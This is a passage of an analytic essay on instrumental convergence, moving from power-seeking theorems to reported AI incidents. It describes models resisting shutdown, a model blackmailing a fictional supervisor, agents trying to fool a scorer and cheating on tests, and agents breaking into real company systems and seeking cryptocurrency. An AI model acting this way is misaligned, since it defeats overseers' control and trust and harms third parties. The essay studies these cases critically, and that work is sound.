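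Steps that the agent can undo hardly change its power. If it can move back and forth between two states, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, its power in them differs by at most 1 − *γ*, where *γ* is the discount rate, or 0.01 when *γ* is 0.99. The theorems therefore apply mainly to choices that permanently rule out some options.

An optimal agent doesn't always move to the most powerful state it can reach. In another appendix example, one move leads to a state from which the agent can reach three places to stay, and its power in that state is 3/4. The other move leads to a state with more direct access to two of those places, where its power is 2/3. Those two places include the best of the three two-thirds of the time, so the agent should choose the less powerful state that often.

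### Agents that don't maximize

The pairing argument hardly depends on maximization. It requires the agent's choice to change when we swap the rewards, and many imperfect agents meet that condition. Turner and Tadepalli turned this into a general theorem. They call a decision procedure retargetable if we can steer it from one set of outcomes to another by shuffling its parameters, such as the value it puts on each outcome. If every setting that leads to outcome set *A* has *n* distinct shuffled versions that lead to set *B*, and no two settings share a version, then at least *n* times as many settings lead to *B* as to *A*.

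In their Pac-Man example, there are six ways to assign the values 10, 5 and 0 to the ghost, the cherry and the apple. A maximizer picks a fruit under four of them and the ghost under two. A satisficer that accepts anything worth at least 3, and picks at random among the acceptable outcomes, always picks a fruit under two of the assignments and has even odds of doing so under the other four. On average it picks a fruit two times in three, the same rate as the maximizer.

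One of their procedures has no goals. It takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to the ghost if the number is 1 and to the fruit otherwise. Five of the six numbers keep him alive, which is a tendency to survive under the theorem's definition. But if the rule sent him to the fruit only on a 6, five of the six numbers would kill him, even though the maze is the same.

Turner and Tadepalli discuss a more realistic case of the same problem in *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. The player can begin with any of five actions. Suppose four of them lead to death and the fifth, climbing down a ladder, doesn't. If we shuffle rewards over the five actions, most reward functions favor one of the four that lead to death. If we shuffle rewards over what could be on the screen a thousand steps later, most reward functions favor the ladder, because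 a living player can bring about many more screens. Turner and Tadepalli think retargetability over actions is less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice. That seems fair, but someone has to decide what to shuffle before we can use the theorem to predict anything.

An agent also needs some skill to be retargetable over outcomes. DQN, a game-playing program that DeepMind published in 2015, explored too poorly to leave the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*. No choice of rewards for the game's items would get it out, so we can't retarget it to the rest of the temple. Later programs explored better and could leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better learning algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and therefore more likely to produce agents that seek power.

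These theorems no longer assume that an agent picks the best outcome, but they still assume that it is good at reaching the outcome it picks.

### Goals learned in training

In 2022 Turner argued that training with a reward doesn't necessarily produce an agent that tries to get reward. Turner and Tadepalli repeat this caution in a footnote to their paper. Reward adjusts the network during training but doesn't ensure that the finished agent will pursue reward in new situations. They also write that their results don't prove anyone will build an AI that seeks power over the world, and may not apply to an AI whose decisions aren't retargetable. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* had already acknowledged that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that designers try to choose good reward functions, so some versions of a function are more likely than others.

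Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, tried to narrow this gap. They start from the goals that fit an agent's training, which are all the reward functions for which its behavior in training was optimal. Their example is an agent trained on CoinRun, a game in which the coin was always at the end of the level during training. The agent could have been pursuing the coin or the end of the level, since both goals fit its training. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

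Now suppose the agent reaches a place it never saw in training, where it can accept shutdown or settle at any of nine spots. Any goal that fits its training will still fit after we swap the reward for shutdown with the reward for one of the spots, because neither came up in training. Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent can collect the reward for shutdown only once but can collect the reward for a spot repeatedly. So if a goal favors shutdown, each of the nine swaps produces a goal that doesn't. At least nine out of ten goals therefore favor avoiding shutdown, and with *n* spots the fraction is at least *n*/(*n* + 1).

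The theorems rest on explicit simplifying assumptions. The agent learns a goal drawn at random from all those that fit its training, and it acts optimally for that goal. It is patient, it can't return to any state it knows from training, and no reward is negative. The last assumption matters more than it seems to. If every state had a negative reward instead, a patient agent would nearly always choose shutdown, because it would receive that reward once instead of forever.

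The assumption that reward functions are drawn at random is the hardest to accept. A huge number of reward functions fit the training levels of CoinRun, including many that reward something bizarre once the coin is moved. When the coin was moved, the agent simply kept running as it had in training, which was not what its designers intended. This is good evidence that training can leave an agent with the wrong goal, but it gives no reason to think that every goal compatible with the training was equally likely.

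### Random desires

Gallow and Tarsney both still assume that the agent maximizes expected utility, and ask how much follows if we know nothing about what it wants.

Gallow finds that an agent with random desires is still biased toward leaving less to chance and keeping its desires as they are. The bias against chance appears when there are more than two options. Suppose two options each lead to a certain outcome and a third tosses a coin between two other outcomes. If the agent values each outcome at a random number between 0 and 1, the coin toss is its best option only 29 percent of the time, rather than a third, because the average of two random numbers is less likely to be very high than a single random number is.

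Gallow also finds a bias toward "choices which afford more choices later on" (quoted in Clark 2026, *The Veto Variable*). Although this sounds close to power-seeking, Gallow would give no better than even odds that such an agent promotes its own survival. Thorstad reports two further reservations of Gallow's: disempowering humanity could reduce an agent's options, for instance by leaving it fewer others to interact with, and a bias toward keeping options open differs from a bias toward maximizing the chance that they stay open.

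Tarsney wants results that, unlike the earlier theorems, don't depend on discounted rewards or a particular kind of environment. The random process that generates the agent's goals needs only to treat all outcomes alike, leave every pattern of preferences possible, and almost never produce complete indifference. One of Tarsney's results concerns a position that offers every gamble another position does, plus others. This result also covers free information, because an agent can ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it.

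Copies turn out to be less reliable. Suppose one position offers a single gamble, which gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. A second position offers a choice between two gambles:

| | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only gamble in the first position | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| One gamble in the second position | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| Other gamble in the second position | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/6 |

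The second position contains a copy of the first, with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, plus an extra gamble. An agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 should choose the first position, and an agent with the opposite preference should choose the second. The two preferences are equally likely, so the extra gamble doesn't make agents more likely to choose the second position. Agents do tend to choose it if it always lets them shift a little probability from the copied gamble toward the outcome they like best.

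Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what such agents are likely to choose. In the earlier veto example, the better position depends on whether the agent is happy with most outcomes or hard to please, and we can't infer which kind is more common from our ignorance of agents' goals.

This difficulty is smaller for an agent that could get absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No other position can be better for it, whatever it wants. But trying to get absolute power may not be worth the risk. Suppose an agent values its best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and a failed attempt leads to the worst. If it expects 0.4 without trying, it should try when its chance of success is above 40 percent, but if it expects 0.95, it should try only when that chance is above 95 percent. A state considering whether to seek hegemony has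 to make the same comparison.

Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict less about an AI system operating among many others of similar strength. Tarsney also notes that a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be enough to worry about. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that 50% is the right estimate.

### One agent and its permutations

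Thorstad objects to the counting itself. In place of shutdown, Thorstad puts Dreamland, a large network of harmless states. We can add Dreamland to the two-room example and see how much the percentages change. Rewards are again random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent can stay in any of Dreamland's ten states.

| Agent | Shutdown or Dreamland | Left room | Right room |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
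| Very patient, maximizes reward | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Very patient, minimizes reward | 24% | 29% | 47% |
| Maximizes reward at the next step only | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Very patient, maximizes reward, with Dreamland instead of shutdown | 76% | 8% | 15% |

The agent that minimizes reward behaves just like the one that maximizes it, but dividing shutdown into ten harmless states reverses the result. The direction of the tendency therefore depends much more on how the states are described than on whether the agent maximizes reward.

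Dreamland offers more to choose from only if the agent cares whether it counts sheep or goats.

Thorstad's other objection is that we learn little about what an agent will do from how it would act if its values were swapped around. This would apply even if we had found the right list of states. Suppose an agent values shutdown at 3, each spot in the left room at 2 and each spot in the right room at 1, so it will shut down. If we swap the values of shutdown and one spot in the right room, we get an agent that goes right. But the original agent acts on its own values and will still shut down.

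Thorstad argues that the theorems don't tell us what kind of agent training is likely to produce. They don't show, for example, that slightly different training would have made an agent that accepts shutdown resist it. Thorstad illustrates this with the choice to help an old lady across the street, which Thorstad values at 1, compared with −100 for robbing her, −150 for blackmailing her and −500 for murdering her. If we shuffle these four numbers among the four acts, three-quarters of the results favor a crime, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad came close to being a criminal. Adding more crimes to the list would raise that fraction without making any of them more likely.

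This is a strong objection to using the count as a forecast. But Thorstad's confidence comes from knowing how people turn out when they are raised reasonably well. Applying the same reasoning to an AI agent requires similar knowledge of how training shapes its values. Thorstad argues that a superintelligent agent would need far less than perfect training to learn that shutting down is better than disempowering humanity. The agent might learn this and still not care, so that argument also depends on evidence about real training.

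Thorstad also doubts that the theorems, which are mostly about avoiding shutdown, support the conclusion people draw from them. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* conjectures that optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but it doesn't prove this. Under its definition, an agent that wants to save the whales seeks power when it puts itself in a better position to save them, even if nobody else loses anything.

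### Optimization without counting

Clark avoids counting goals by reasoning about a single one. If people can revoke an agent's goal at any time, the agent is less likely to achieve it, however common that goal is among all possible ones. Clark concludes that, other things being equal, the agent has a reason to make people less likely to intervene. It could do this by obeying them, making itself indispensable, or removing them.

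The argument doesn't need counting because it assumes more about the agent. It assumes that the agent treats its goal as settled and sees no value in having its mistakes corrected. Clark also assumes that the agent maximizes expected attainment of its goal, and accepts that the argument doesn't cover agents with incomplete preferences, which can't rank every pair of outcomes. The argument shows only that an incentive exists, and Clark concedes that this isn't a prediction when the size of the incentive is unknown.

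Optimization and counting therefore support different parts of the case. Even-handed counting explains why agents tend to end up where there are more outcomes, whether or not they maximize. Optimization gives an agent a reason to give something up for more options, as in the earlier example of the locked door. The dangerous kind of power-seeking requires sacrifices and carries risks, so the retargetability theorem supports worries about it less than the paper's title suggests.

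The common-cause hypothesis fits AI theory only in part. If organisms, firms and states turned out not to optimize, the counting results would still hold, but they wouldn't support the other three fields, where nobody counts goals. An error in the counting could undermine the AI theorems without affecting Krebs's observations of great tits. AI theory is therefore more independent of the other fields than its reliance on Bellman and von Neumann suggested. Its reasoning is separate, but it doesn't add independent evidence, because none of the proofs required observing an agent.

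## Does the behavior of current AI systems give evidence free of the assumption?

Researchers can now observe capable AI agents, which Omohundro couldn't do in 2008. In 2025 and 2026, researchers tested whether language models would accept being switched off, and investigators studied several cases in which AI agents broke into real companies' computers. These records can support instrumental convergence in a way the theorems can't, as long as the people who compiled them didn't assume optimization in their descriptions.

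### Training and description

Optimization can enter the study of an AI agent through its training. A developer's computers repeatedly adjust the numbers inside a network so that its output scores better on some measure. Engineers wrote that measure into a program, so we know it exists without needing a theory of agents.

An analyst can also introduce the assumption of optimization when describing an agent's behavior. A log may show that an agent copied a password. An analyst who concludes that it did so to improve its chance of success has assumed that the agent is an optimizer, which the log alone doesn't establish.

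The training doesn't settle which description is right. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that language models don't look like maximizers of any kind, because they learned mostly by imitating human text. Their training did optimize how well they predicted that text, but a good predictor of people will tend to act like a person. The essay adds that newer reasoning models are then trained further, with rewards for correct answers to problems that a computer can check, and that this may push them back toward optimization.

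When an agent takes something nobody asked it to take, it may be doing so because that helps it reach its goal. It may also be imitating human writing, which is full of characters who fight to survive, or it may have misread its instructions. If it works alongside other agents, it may be copying them.

### Shutdown tests

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reviews the experiments on shutdown. In the most famous one, researchers gave Anthropic's Claude 4 fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Claude 4 threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor canceled the shutdown. An optimizer with almost any goal might do that, but so might a model imitating a character in a thriller with this plot, so the experiment can't show which explanation is correct.

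Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues ran a less dramatic test. They asked 13 models to solve a list of math problems, using a command to call up each new problem. Partway through, they told each model that its next use of the command would shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4) resisted between 88 and 95 percent of the time.

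An instruction to comply with shutdown requests cut resistance to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 percent of the time when also told to shut down even if this interfered with its task. Its rate fell to 2 percent when the instruction took priority over all others.

Researchers at Google DeepMind then made the strengthened instructions clearer for three leading models. When they explained that the way to shut down was to call up the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that they were being shut down because a more capable system would replace them, and that they would be wiped out. If the models had resisted to survive, this news should have made them resist more. If they had resisted to finish the problems, neither clarification should have reduced the resistance, since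 shutdown would still have stopped them from finishing. The results fit much better with the models having been confused about which instruction took priority.

That is a good example of a test in which the explanations predict different behavior, though it used one task and three models. Thorstad also points out that the models Schlatter and colleagues tested had no chance to do serious harm, and that the resistance that remained under clearer instructions came mostly from Grok 4.

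### The break-in at Hugging Face

Shutdown tests are about survival, but we can look for evidence about resources in accidents where agents took access that nobody had offered them. The largest occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on tens of thousands of agents that it meant to keep isolated from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the nonprofit evaluator METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data.

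To pass the test, an agent had to retrieve a secret code from a program by exploiting a specified flaw. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken in the specified way, and most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had these impossible tasks. They soon worked out what the codes were. But they expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the codes, so they spent days trying to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the codes.

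METR had AI programs read the records of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour and tag each agent's apparent motives. An agent could have several.

| Apparent motive for joining | Agents out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
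| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials come closest to showing instrumental convergence, because access to computers is useful for many purposes. Agents often couldn't explain how the attack would help them and hoped to find something interesting. An agent that values options in general would behave this way, but so would one that was copying the other agents.

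The tags are also after-the-fact interpretations, which METR's investigators didn't have time to check in detail. Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the attackers, did the analysis, and METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. The agents stated purposes throughout their written reasoning, so a program looking for motives was bound to find many.

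Some of the agents' actions don't fit the idea of each maximizing its own score. Several risked or gave up their own runs to get information that only other agents could use. One of them still had a very large budget and worried about forfeiting its chance, but then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." We could still call this optimal if we said the agent's objective was the group's success. Another agent behaved more like a textbook optimizer. It called off an experiment after estimating that the experiment had perhaps more than a 20 percent chance of spoiling the agent's own result and less than a 5 percent chance of being useful.

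Copying explains more of the agents' participation in the attack than misread instructions do. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 percent joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it." An OpenAI researcher also told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. Misread instructions explain little, because agents often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and METR found none that had concluded it was an intended part.

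### How far copying goes

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) measured copying directly in 17 experiments. Vaid gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could therefore fail honestly, report the problem, or cheat.

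Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' work. When the record contained a cheat marked as accepted, 94 percent of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4 percent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid added a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and that the cheater had been penalized. An agent that cared only about getting its work accepted should then ignore the cheat, while an agent that simply copied should ignore the added line. Copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. The agents responded to the line, as an optimizer would, but about two-thirds of them still copied a cheat that had apparently been penalized.

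Many agents could find a cheat without seeing one first. Lone agents had no example to copy, but they cheated in 30 of 68 cases after reading that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. Team agents with an empty record and without that sentence cheated in 4 of 68 cases. A hint about what would count as success was therefore enough to make many agents cheat. The models also differed. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat 84 times and reported the faulty test every time.

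Vaid's results are about cheating on a programming test, which isn't power-seeking, but they affect how we should count the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If 700 copies of two models read each other's messages and then do the same thing, they are not 700 independent observations, much like the doctor's thermometers that were all calibrated against the same reference.

### Agents working alone

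Copying can't explain much about the four intrusions that Anthropic assessed in September 2026, because each Claude model worked alone. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in which they had to retrieve a hidden code from a fictional company. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected.

Anthropic had described three of the incidents in July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs. It judged those incidents closer to operational failures at the time, since Claude appeared to believe that its targets were part of a simulation. In September, although the records of the three incidents hadn't changed, Anthropic attributed the same behavior to recklessness and biased reasoning, and conceded that it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

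To test its new interpretation, Anthropic restarted the models partway through the incidents and edited what they saw. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company whose name nearly matched that of the fictional one. In replays of a key moment, it went on to interact with the company's systems about 69 percent of the time. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed this rate, but a notice that access wasn't permitted cut it to about 23 percent, and an explicit prohibition in the model's instructions cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have misjudged what it was allowed to do, so misread instructions are a good explanation in this case.

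Claude Mythos 5 is a harder case. It planned to publish harmful software that its target would install, and it needed an email account to do so. It looked for a phone number to get the account, and for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. Nobody had told it to seek money, but it did so as a means to something else. When that failed, it found a free email service and continued with its plan. Anthropic found no sign in any of the four cases that a model had goals beyond its assigned task.

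Mythos 5 usually wrote that it was in a simulation. In replays from just before it committed to the plan, adding evidence that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 percent. It went ahead with the plan in about 45 percent of runs, with or without the evidence. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet reliably stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

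Anthropic also tried reminding Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. It stopped in 90 percent of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40 percent when it had taken three more steps since. An optimizer has no obvious reason to give an instruction less weight because it is three steps old. A system that tends to continue whatever it has been doing would behave this way, and Anthropic suspects such a "momentum effect". The replays may exaggerate the effect because they began after the model had gone wrong.

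Two of the models quit or tried to quit their tasks. Anthropic gave an internal research model a way to end an impossible task without penalty. In replays starting when its target went offline, the model always ended the task within four steps. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had tried to abandon its task eight times during the real incident, but the command to quit was broken. These models did not try to keep running for its own sake, but an optimizer might also quit if it predicted no further gain from continuing.

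### Changing the training

Experiments that change an agent's training can show what optimization does without describing the agent as an optimizer. Anthropic ran eight of its ordinary models in a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, and none of them attacked. It also tested a version of Claude Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in settings that encourage reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in grading to earn a high score. That version attacked in 38 percent of runs, while the ordinary Opus 4.8 never did.

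Training can also reduce such behavior. Anthropic continued training a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more tasks designed to teach appropriate limits, such as impossible tasks that rewarded it only for accepting failure. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. Anthropic now considers it a mistake to have left such tasks out of the released model's training.

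These comparisons are better evidence than the motives in a transcript, because Anthropic knew which training each version had received. They support the conclusion that what the training rewarded made a large difference, which is a narrower claim than instrumental convergence. Anthropic couldn't trace Mythos 5's behavior to a single cause, and METR's investigation didn't cover training. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that METR wants independent investigators to ask whether such misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs.

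### A test that could tell the explanations apart

The agents in these break-ins all had much the same goal of retrieving a hidden code. Their assignment was also to break into a computer, so unauthorized access was close to what they had been asked to do. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about agents with widely different goals. Evidence from evolution has a similar limitation, because fitness was the single objective for a million species.

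Anthropic has tested some other goals by giving eight models simulated tasks in software engineering, data engineering and computer system maintenance that they couldn't complete without probing or crossing a boundary. The share of runs in which a model tried to cross ranged from 70 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to zero for Claude Mythos 5.1, the most capable of the eight, so greater capability doesn't always bring more of this behavior. But crossing was useful in every task, so these tests can't show whether the models did it for that reason.

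A better test would give agents many ordinary tasks, such as planning a menu or sorting photographs, and let them come across a spare account with extra computing power that the task doesn't mention. Researchers would decide beforehand that using the account counts as acquiring a resource, and could then change one feature of the situation at a time. Vaid similarly defined cheating before each experiment and had AI readers apply the definition without knowing which condition an agent had been in.

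| If agents take the account because they are... | they should take it less often when... |
| --- | --- |
| pursuing a useful means | it can't help with the task |
| imitating human writing | the situation no longer resembles a familiar story |
| misreading their instructions | the instructions clearly put it off limits |
| copying other agents | they see no record of others taking it |

The most informative cases would be those in which the useful choice differs from what other agents have done. An optimizer should take a useful account that no other agent has taken and ignore a useless one that every other agent has taken. An agent that only copies others should do the reverse.

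The agents would also have to believe the situation was real. In Anthropic's simulated break-ins, the models did serious harm only in runs where they had written, correctly, that something about the situation was fake.

Finally, the researchers would have to commit to a claim about the agent's objective before seeing the results. Otherwise, if the agent left a useful account alone, they could explain that away by saying it valued obedience.

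## Is optimization a fact about these systems or a habit of their modelers?

A defender of the four fields can argue that their modelers all assume optimization because it shapes all four of their subjects. Natural selection, competition between firms, conflict between states and AI training may all be real optimizing processes. Engineers who design bridges, fountains and golf balls likewise all assume gravity, and nobody finds their agreement suspicious, because gravity acts on all three.

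If this is right, the agreement between the fields is stronger evidence. In the earlier example with invented numbers, four reports of power-seeking had a combined likelihood ratio of only 1.64 if there was an even chance that a shared framework had forced them. If researchers are good at telling where the framework fits, so that the chance it forced the reports is 90 percent when the tendency to seek power is real and 10 percent when it isn't, the ratio rises to 9. A fifth or a fiftieth field would hardly change it, because nearly all of the evidence now comes from the researchers' good judgment in adopting the framework. We can trust engineers' judgment about gravity because people have measured it independently of bridges, with pendulums and falling weights, and the assumption of optimization needs similar support.

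The case for treating optimization as a fact about the system is strongest for training, because engineers write down the measure that training improves. Selection is strong among Lenski's bacteria but weak among modern states. Grafen and Okasha justify describing even organisms as maximizers only under certain conditions.

### What a process selects and what its products pursue

A process can optimize without producing anything that optimizes. A sieve, for example, selects small stones, but the stones aren't trying to be small. Arbital describes landing on a distant planet and finding a huge structure of metal pipes and superconducting cables. You would guess that intelligent beings had built it to move matter and energy efficiently, even if you didn't know why they wanted to. That is a reasonable inference about the builders, but the pipes have no goals.

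AI training can produce a less obvious version of this gap. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe an agent that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monster attacks. It learned to pick up shields, which protected it. When the researchers moved it to an environment without monsters, it kept collecting shields, though this now wasted effort.

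Training had selected for a high score. During training, an agent that picked up shields for protection would have behaved just like one that picked them up out of habit, so both would have scored the same. The two would behave differently only in new situations.

| Situation | Agent that uses shields as a means | Agent with a shield habit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monsters and shields, as in training | Collects shields | Collects shields |
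| Shields but no monsters | Leaves the shields | Collects shields |
| Monsters, and an unfamiliar tool that protects better | Takes the tool | Collects shields |

The agent's behavior without monsters fits the habit better, although an agent that still expected monsters would behave the same way. Instrumental convergence is about agents that use resources as a means. People worry about it in large part because such an agent could work out that a resource it had never seen before was useful. An agent with a shield habit might collect more shields than its owners want, but it would have no reason to start collecting money or computers.

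Evolution has left similar habits in people. Arbital gives the example of curiosity. Humans want to know things for their own sake, not only as a means to having offspring. So even if every field studies a real optimizing process, knowing the process isn't enough to infer the goals of what it produces. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), a theory that could predict an agent's goals from its training would be an important advance, but no one has developed one yet.

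### If an agent chooses by consequences

Another defense avoids this problem by limiting which agents the claim covers. On Arbital's account, instrumental convergence applies only to agents that choose actions for their expected consequences, which the article calls consequentialists. Nearly everyone on an airplane has a ticket because they wanted to go somewhere and expected a ticket to get them there, not because they all enjoy buying tickets. Similarly, an AI agent that chose its actions by their consequences could collect resources without a separate urge to do so.

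On this reading, the thesis is that if an agent is a consequentialist, then for most goals it will tend to seek resources. Because the claim is conditional, it is legitimate to assume optimization without showing that any particular system is a consequentialist.

The four fields can then illustrate the conditional, though some of their best-known examples don't. Bacteria and trees don't foresee consequences, so the conditional doesn't cover them. Executives planning a merger and ministers planning a war do foresee them, at least sometimes, but they are people. None of these examples can show that a future AI system will be a consequentialist. Arbital states that the claim concerns the range of possible agents and doesn't predict what any laboratory will build.

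The article also lists what an agent would need before the conditional applied to it. For example, the agent would have to understand that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more computing power. According to the article, AI programs in 2016 were well short of this. Current agents are much closer, as Claude Mythos 5's search for money showed. But Arbital also mentions a route that requires no such understanding. If programmers give a system more computing power and it then does better, training may reinforce whatever the system did to get that power, much as training reinforced picking up shields.

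Whether developers will build consequentialists depends partly on engineering and money. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's argument that systems with goals are well suited to complicated tasks, so developers may build them on purpose or get them by accident. Eric Drexler replies that advanced AI doesn't need goals in this sense. We can't settle this disagreement by surveying bacteria and empires.

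### Everybody maximizes something

To know whether an agent is an optimizer, we need to know what would count as evidence that it isn't. The economist Lawrence Boland argued in 1981 that nothing could count against the economists' version of the claim, "For all decision makers there is something they maximize" (as quoted by Mongin). A critic might find somebody who doesn't maximize money, comfort or happiness, but that person could still be maximizing something the critic hasn't thought of, and nobody can check every possibility.

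It is easy to invent a score that fits an agent's behavior. Omohundro's driver, who goes around in circles, might be in New York on Monday, Memphis on Tuesday and Chicago on Wednesday. If her score depends only on which city she is in, no set of scores fits her preferences, because New York would have to score higher than Chicago, Memphis higher than New York, and Chicago higher than Memphis. But if her score can also depend on the day, we can give her one point for New York on Monday, one for Memphis on Tuesday and one for Chicago on Wednesday. No other route would then score higher than hers. Such a score is plausible, since she might be making deliveries.

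A driver who spends each of three days in one of three cities has 27 possible itineraries. If she can go wherever she likes and ranks the cities in a strict order that never changes, she will spend all three days in her favorite, which only three itineraries allow. The claim that she maximizes a score based on the city alone therefore rules out the other 24. If the score can also depend on the day, the claim rules out none, because every itinerary maximizes some such score.

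The claim that a system optimizes a score is informative only if we limit what that score can depend on, and choose the limit before we see the system's behavior. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any agent whose situation fully determines its action perfectly maximizes some function of its own actions. They avoid this problem by letting the score depend on states of the world but not on actions, and note that one could also penalize complicated scores.

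The empty version of the claim doesn't help predict power-seeking either. If the driver gets points only for the trip she actually takes, a second truck wouldn't raise her score. She has a reason to want more resources only if her score depends on results that more resources could improve, and that more specific claim about her score could easily be false.

### Will training remove agents that others can exploit?

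Omohundro hoped to show that any sufficiently capable agent must be an optimizer, because rivals could exploit one that wasn't. If maximizing expected utility is the only way to avoid being exploited, training and competition should eliminate agents that don't do it.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley (writing as EJT) replies that no theorem shows this is the only way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern didn't prove that others could exploit every agent that violates one of their conditions. Thornley thinks Omohundro overlooked the condition that the agent can compare any two options.

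Suppose an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album. If it were indifferent between them, adding a dollar to the egg would make it prefer the egg and the dollar to the album. But the dollar may make no difference, because the agent can't rank the egg against the album. Now suppose it has the egg and the dollar. Somebody offers to swap them for the album, and then to swap the album for the egg alone. The agent has no objection to either trade, but if it accepts both, it loses a dollar.

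The agent can avoid this by never choosing anything it considers worse than an option it has already turned down, even if it still can't rank eggs and albums. Once it has given up the egg and the dollar, it will refuse the egg alone and keep the album. Thornley shows that this rule never makes the agent choose against its own preferences if those preferences aren't circular, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

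The philosopher Johan Gustafsson holds that a rational agent should consider only the options still open to it, which would make the rule irrational. Thornley answers that the question is what AI agents will do, and that they might well follow a rule that protects them. A commenter on Thornley's post objected that an AI system could maximize expected utility in every situation except one that never comes up. Such a system would technically violate the conditions, but that wouldn't reassure anyone. The commenter also challenged Thornley to describe a powerful and useful system that can't rank some of its options and doesn't seem very dumb.

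That is a fair challenge, but the point about situations that never come up also weakens Omohundro's argument, because training removes only the weaknesses that lower an agent's score. An agent that plans menus could have circular preferences among three soups for years if nobody offered to trade it one soup for another. Tarsney is also skeptical of the argument, and cites Thornley and a separate paper by Adam Bales.

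Consistency also takes computing power, and *Math for AI safety* counts the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power as a serious drawback. Company boards get by without consistency, and competition hasn't made companies give up voting. For example, if three directors rank three plans A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.

The argument from exploitation gives some reason to expect training to make agents more consistent where inconsistency leads to losses. *Utility Engineering* (2025) tested language models' preferences for consistency and found that larger models mostly met the conditions for expected utility. But an agent with perfectly consistent preferences may still want very little, or nothing that extra power would help it get.

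### Measuring goal-directedness

Other researchers have tried to measure how far a system's behavior is directed at a goal. MacDermott and colleagues use the example of a mouse with cheese somewhere to its left or right. They predict its movements by assuming that it is after the cheese, with whatever level of skill fits best, and compare this with guessing at random. If the mouse goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the average log probability of its moves is

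0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50

The figure for random guesses is ln 0.5, or −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that wanders at random scores 0. One that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, and so does one that always runs away from it, because its behavior is just as unlikely to be an accident.

Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, and Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) used a stronger one in *Agents and Devices*. They moved an object around a grid with walls and four balloons. An "agent" model assumed that the object was heading for one of the balloons but sometimes made mistakes. A "device" model predicted each move only from the object's last move and the square in front of it. In the table, lower numbers are better, and a difference of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

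| Path | Device model | Agent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 92.1 |

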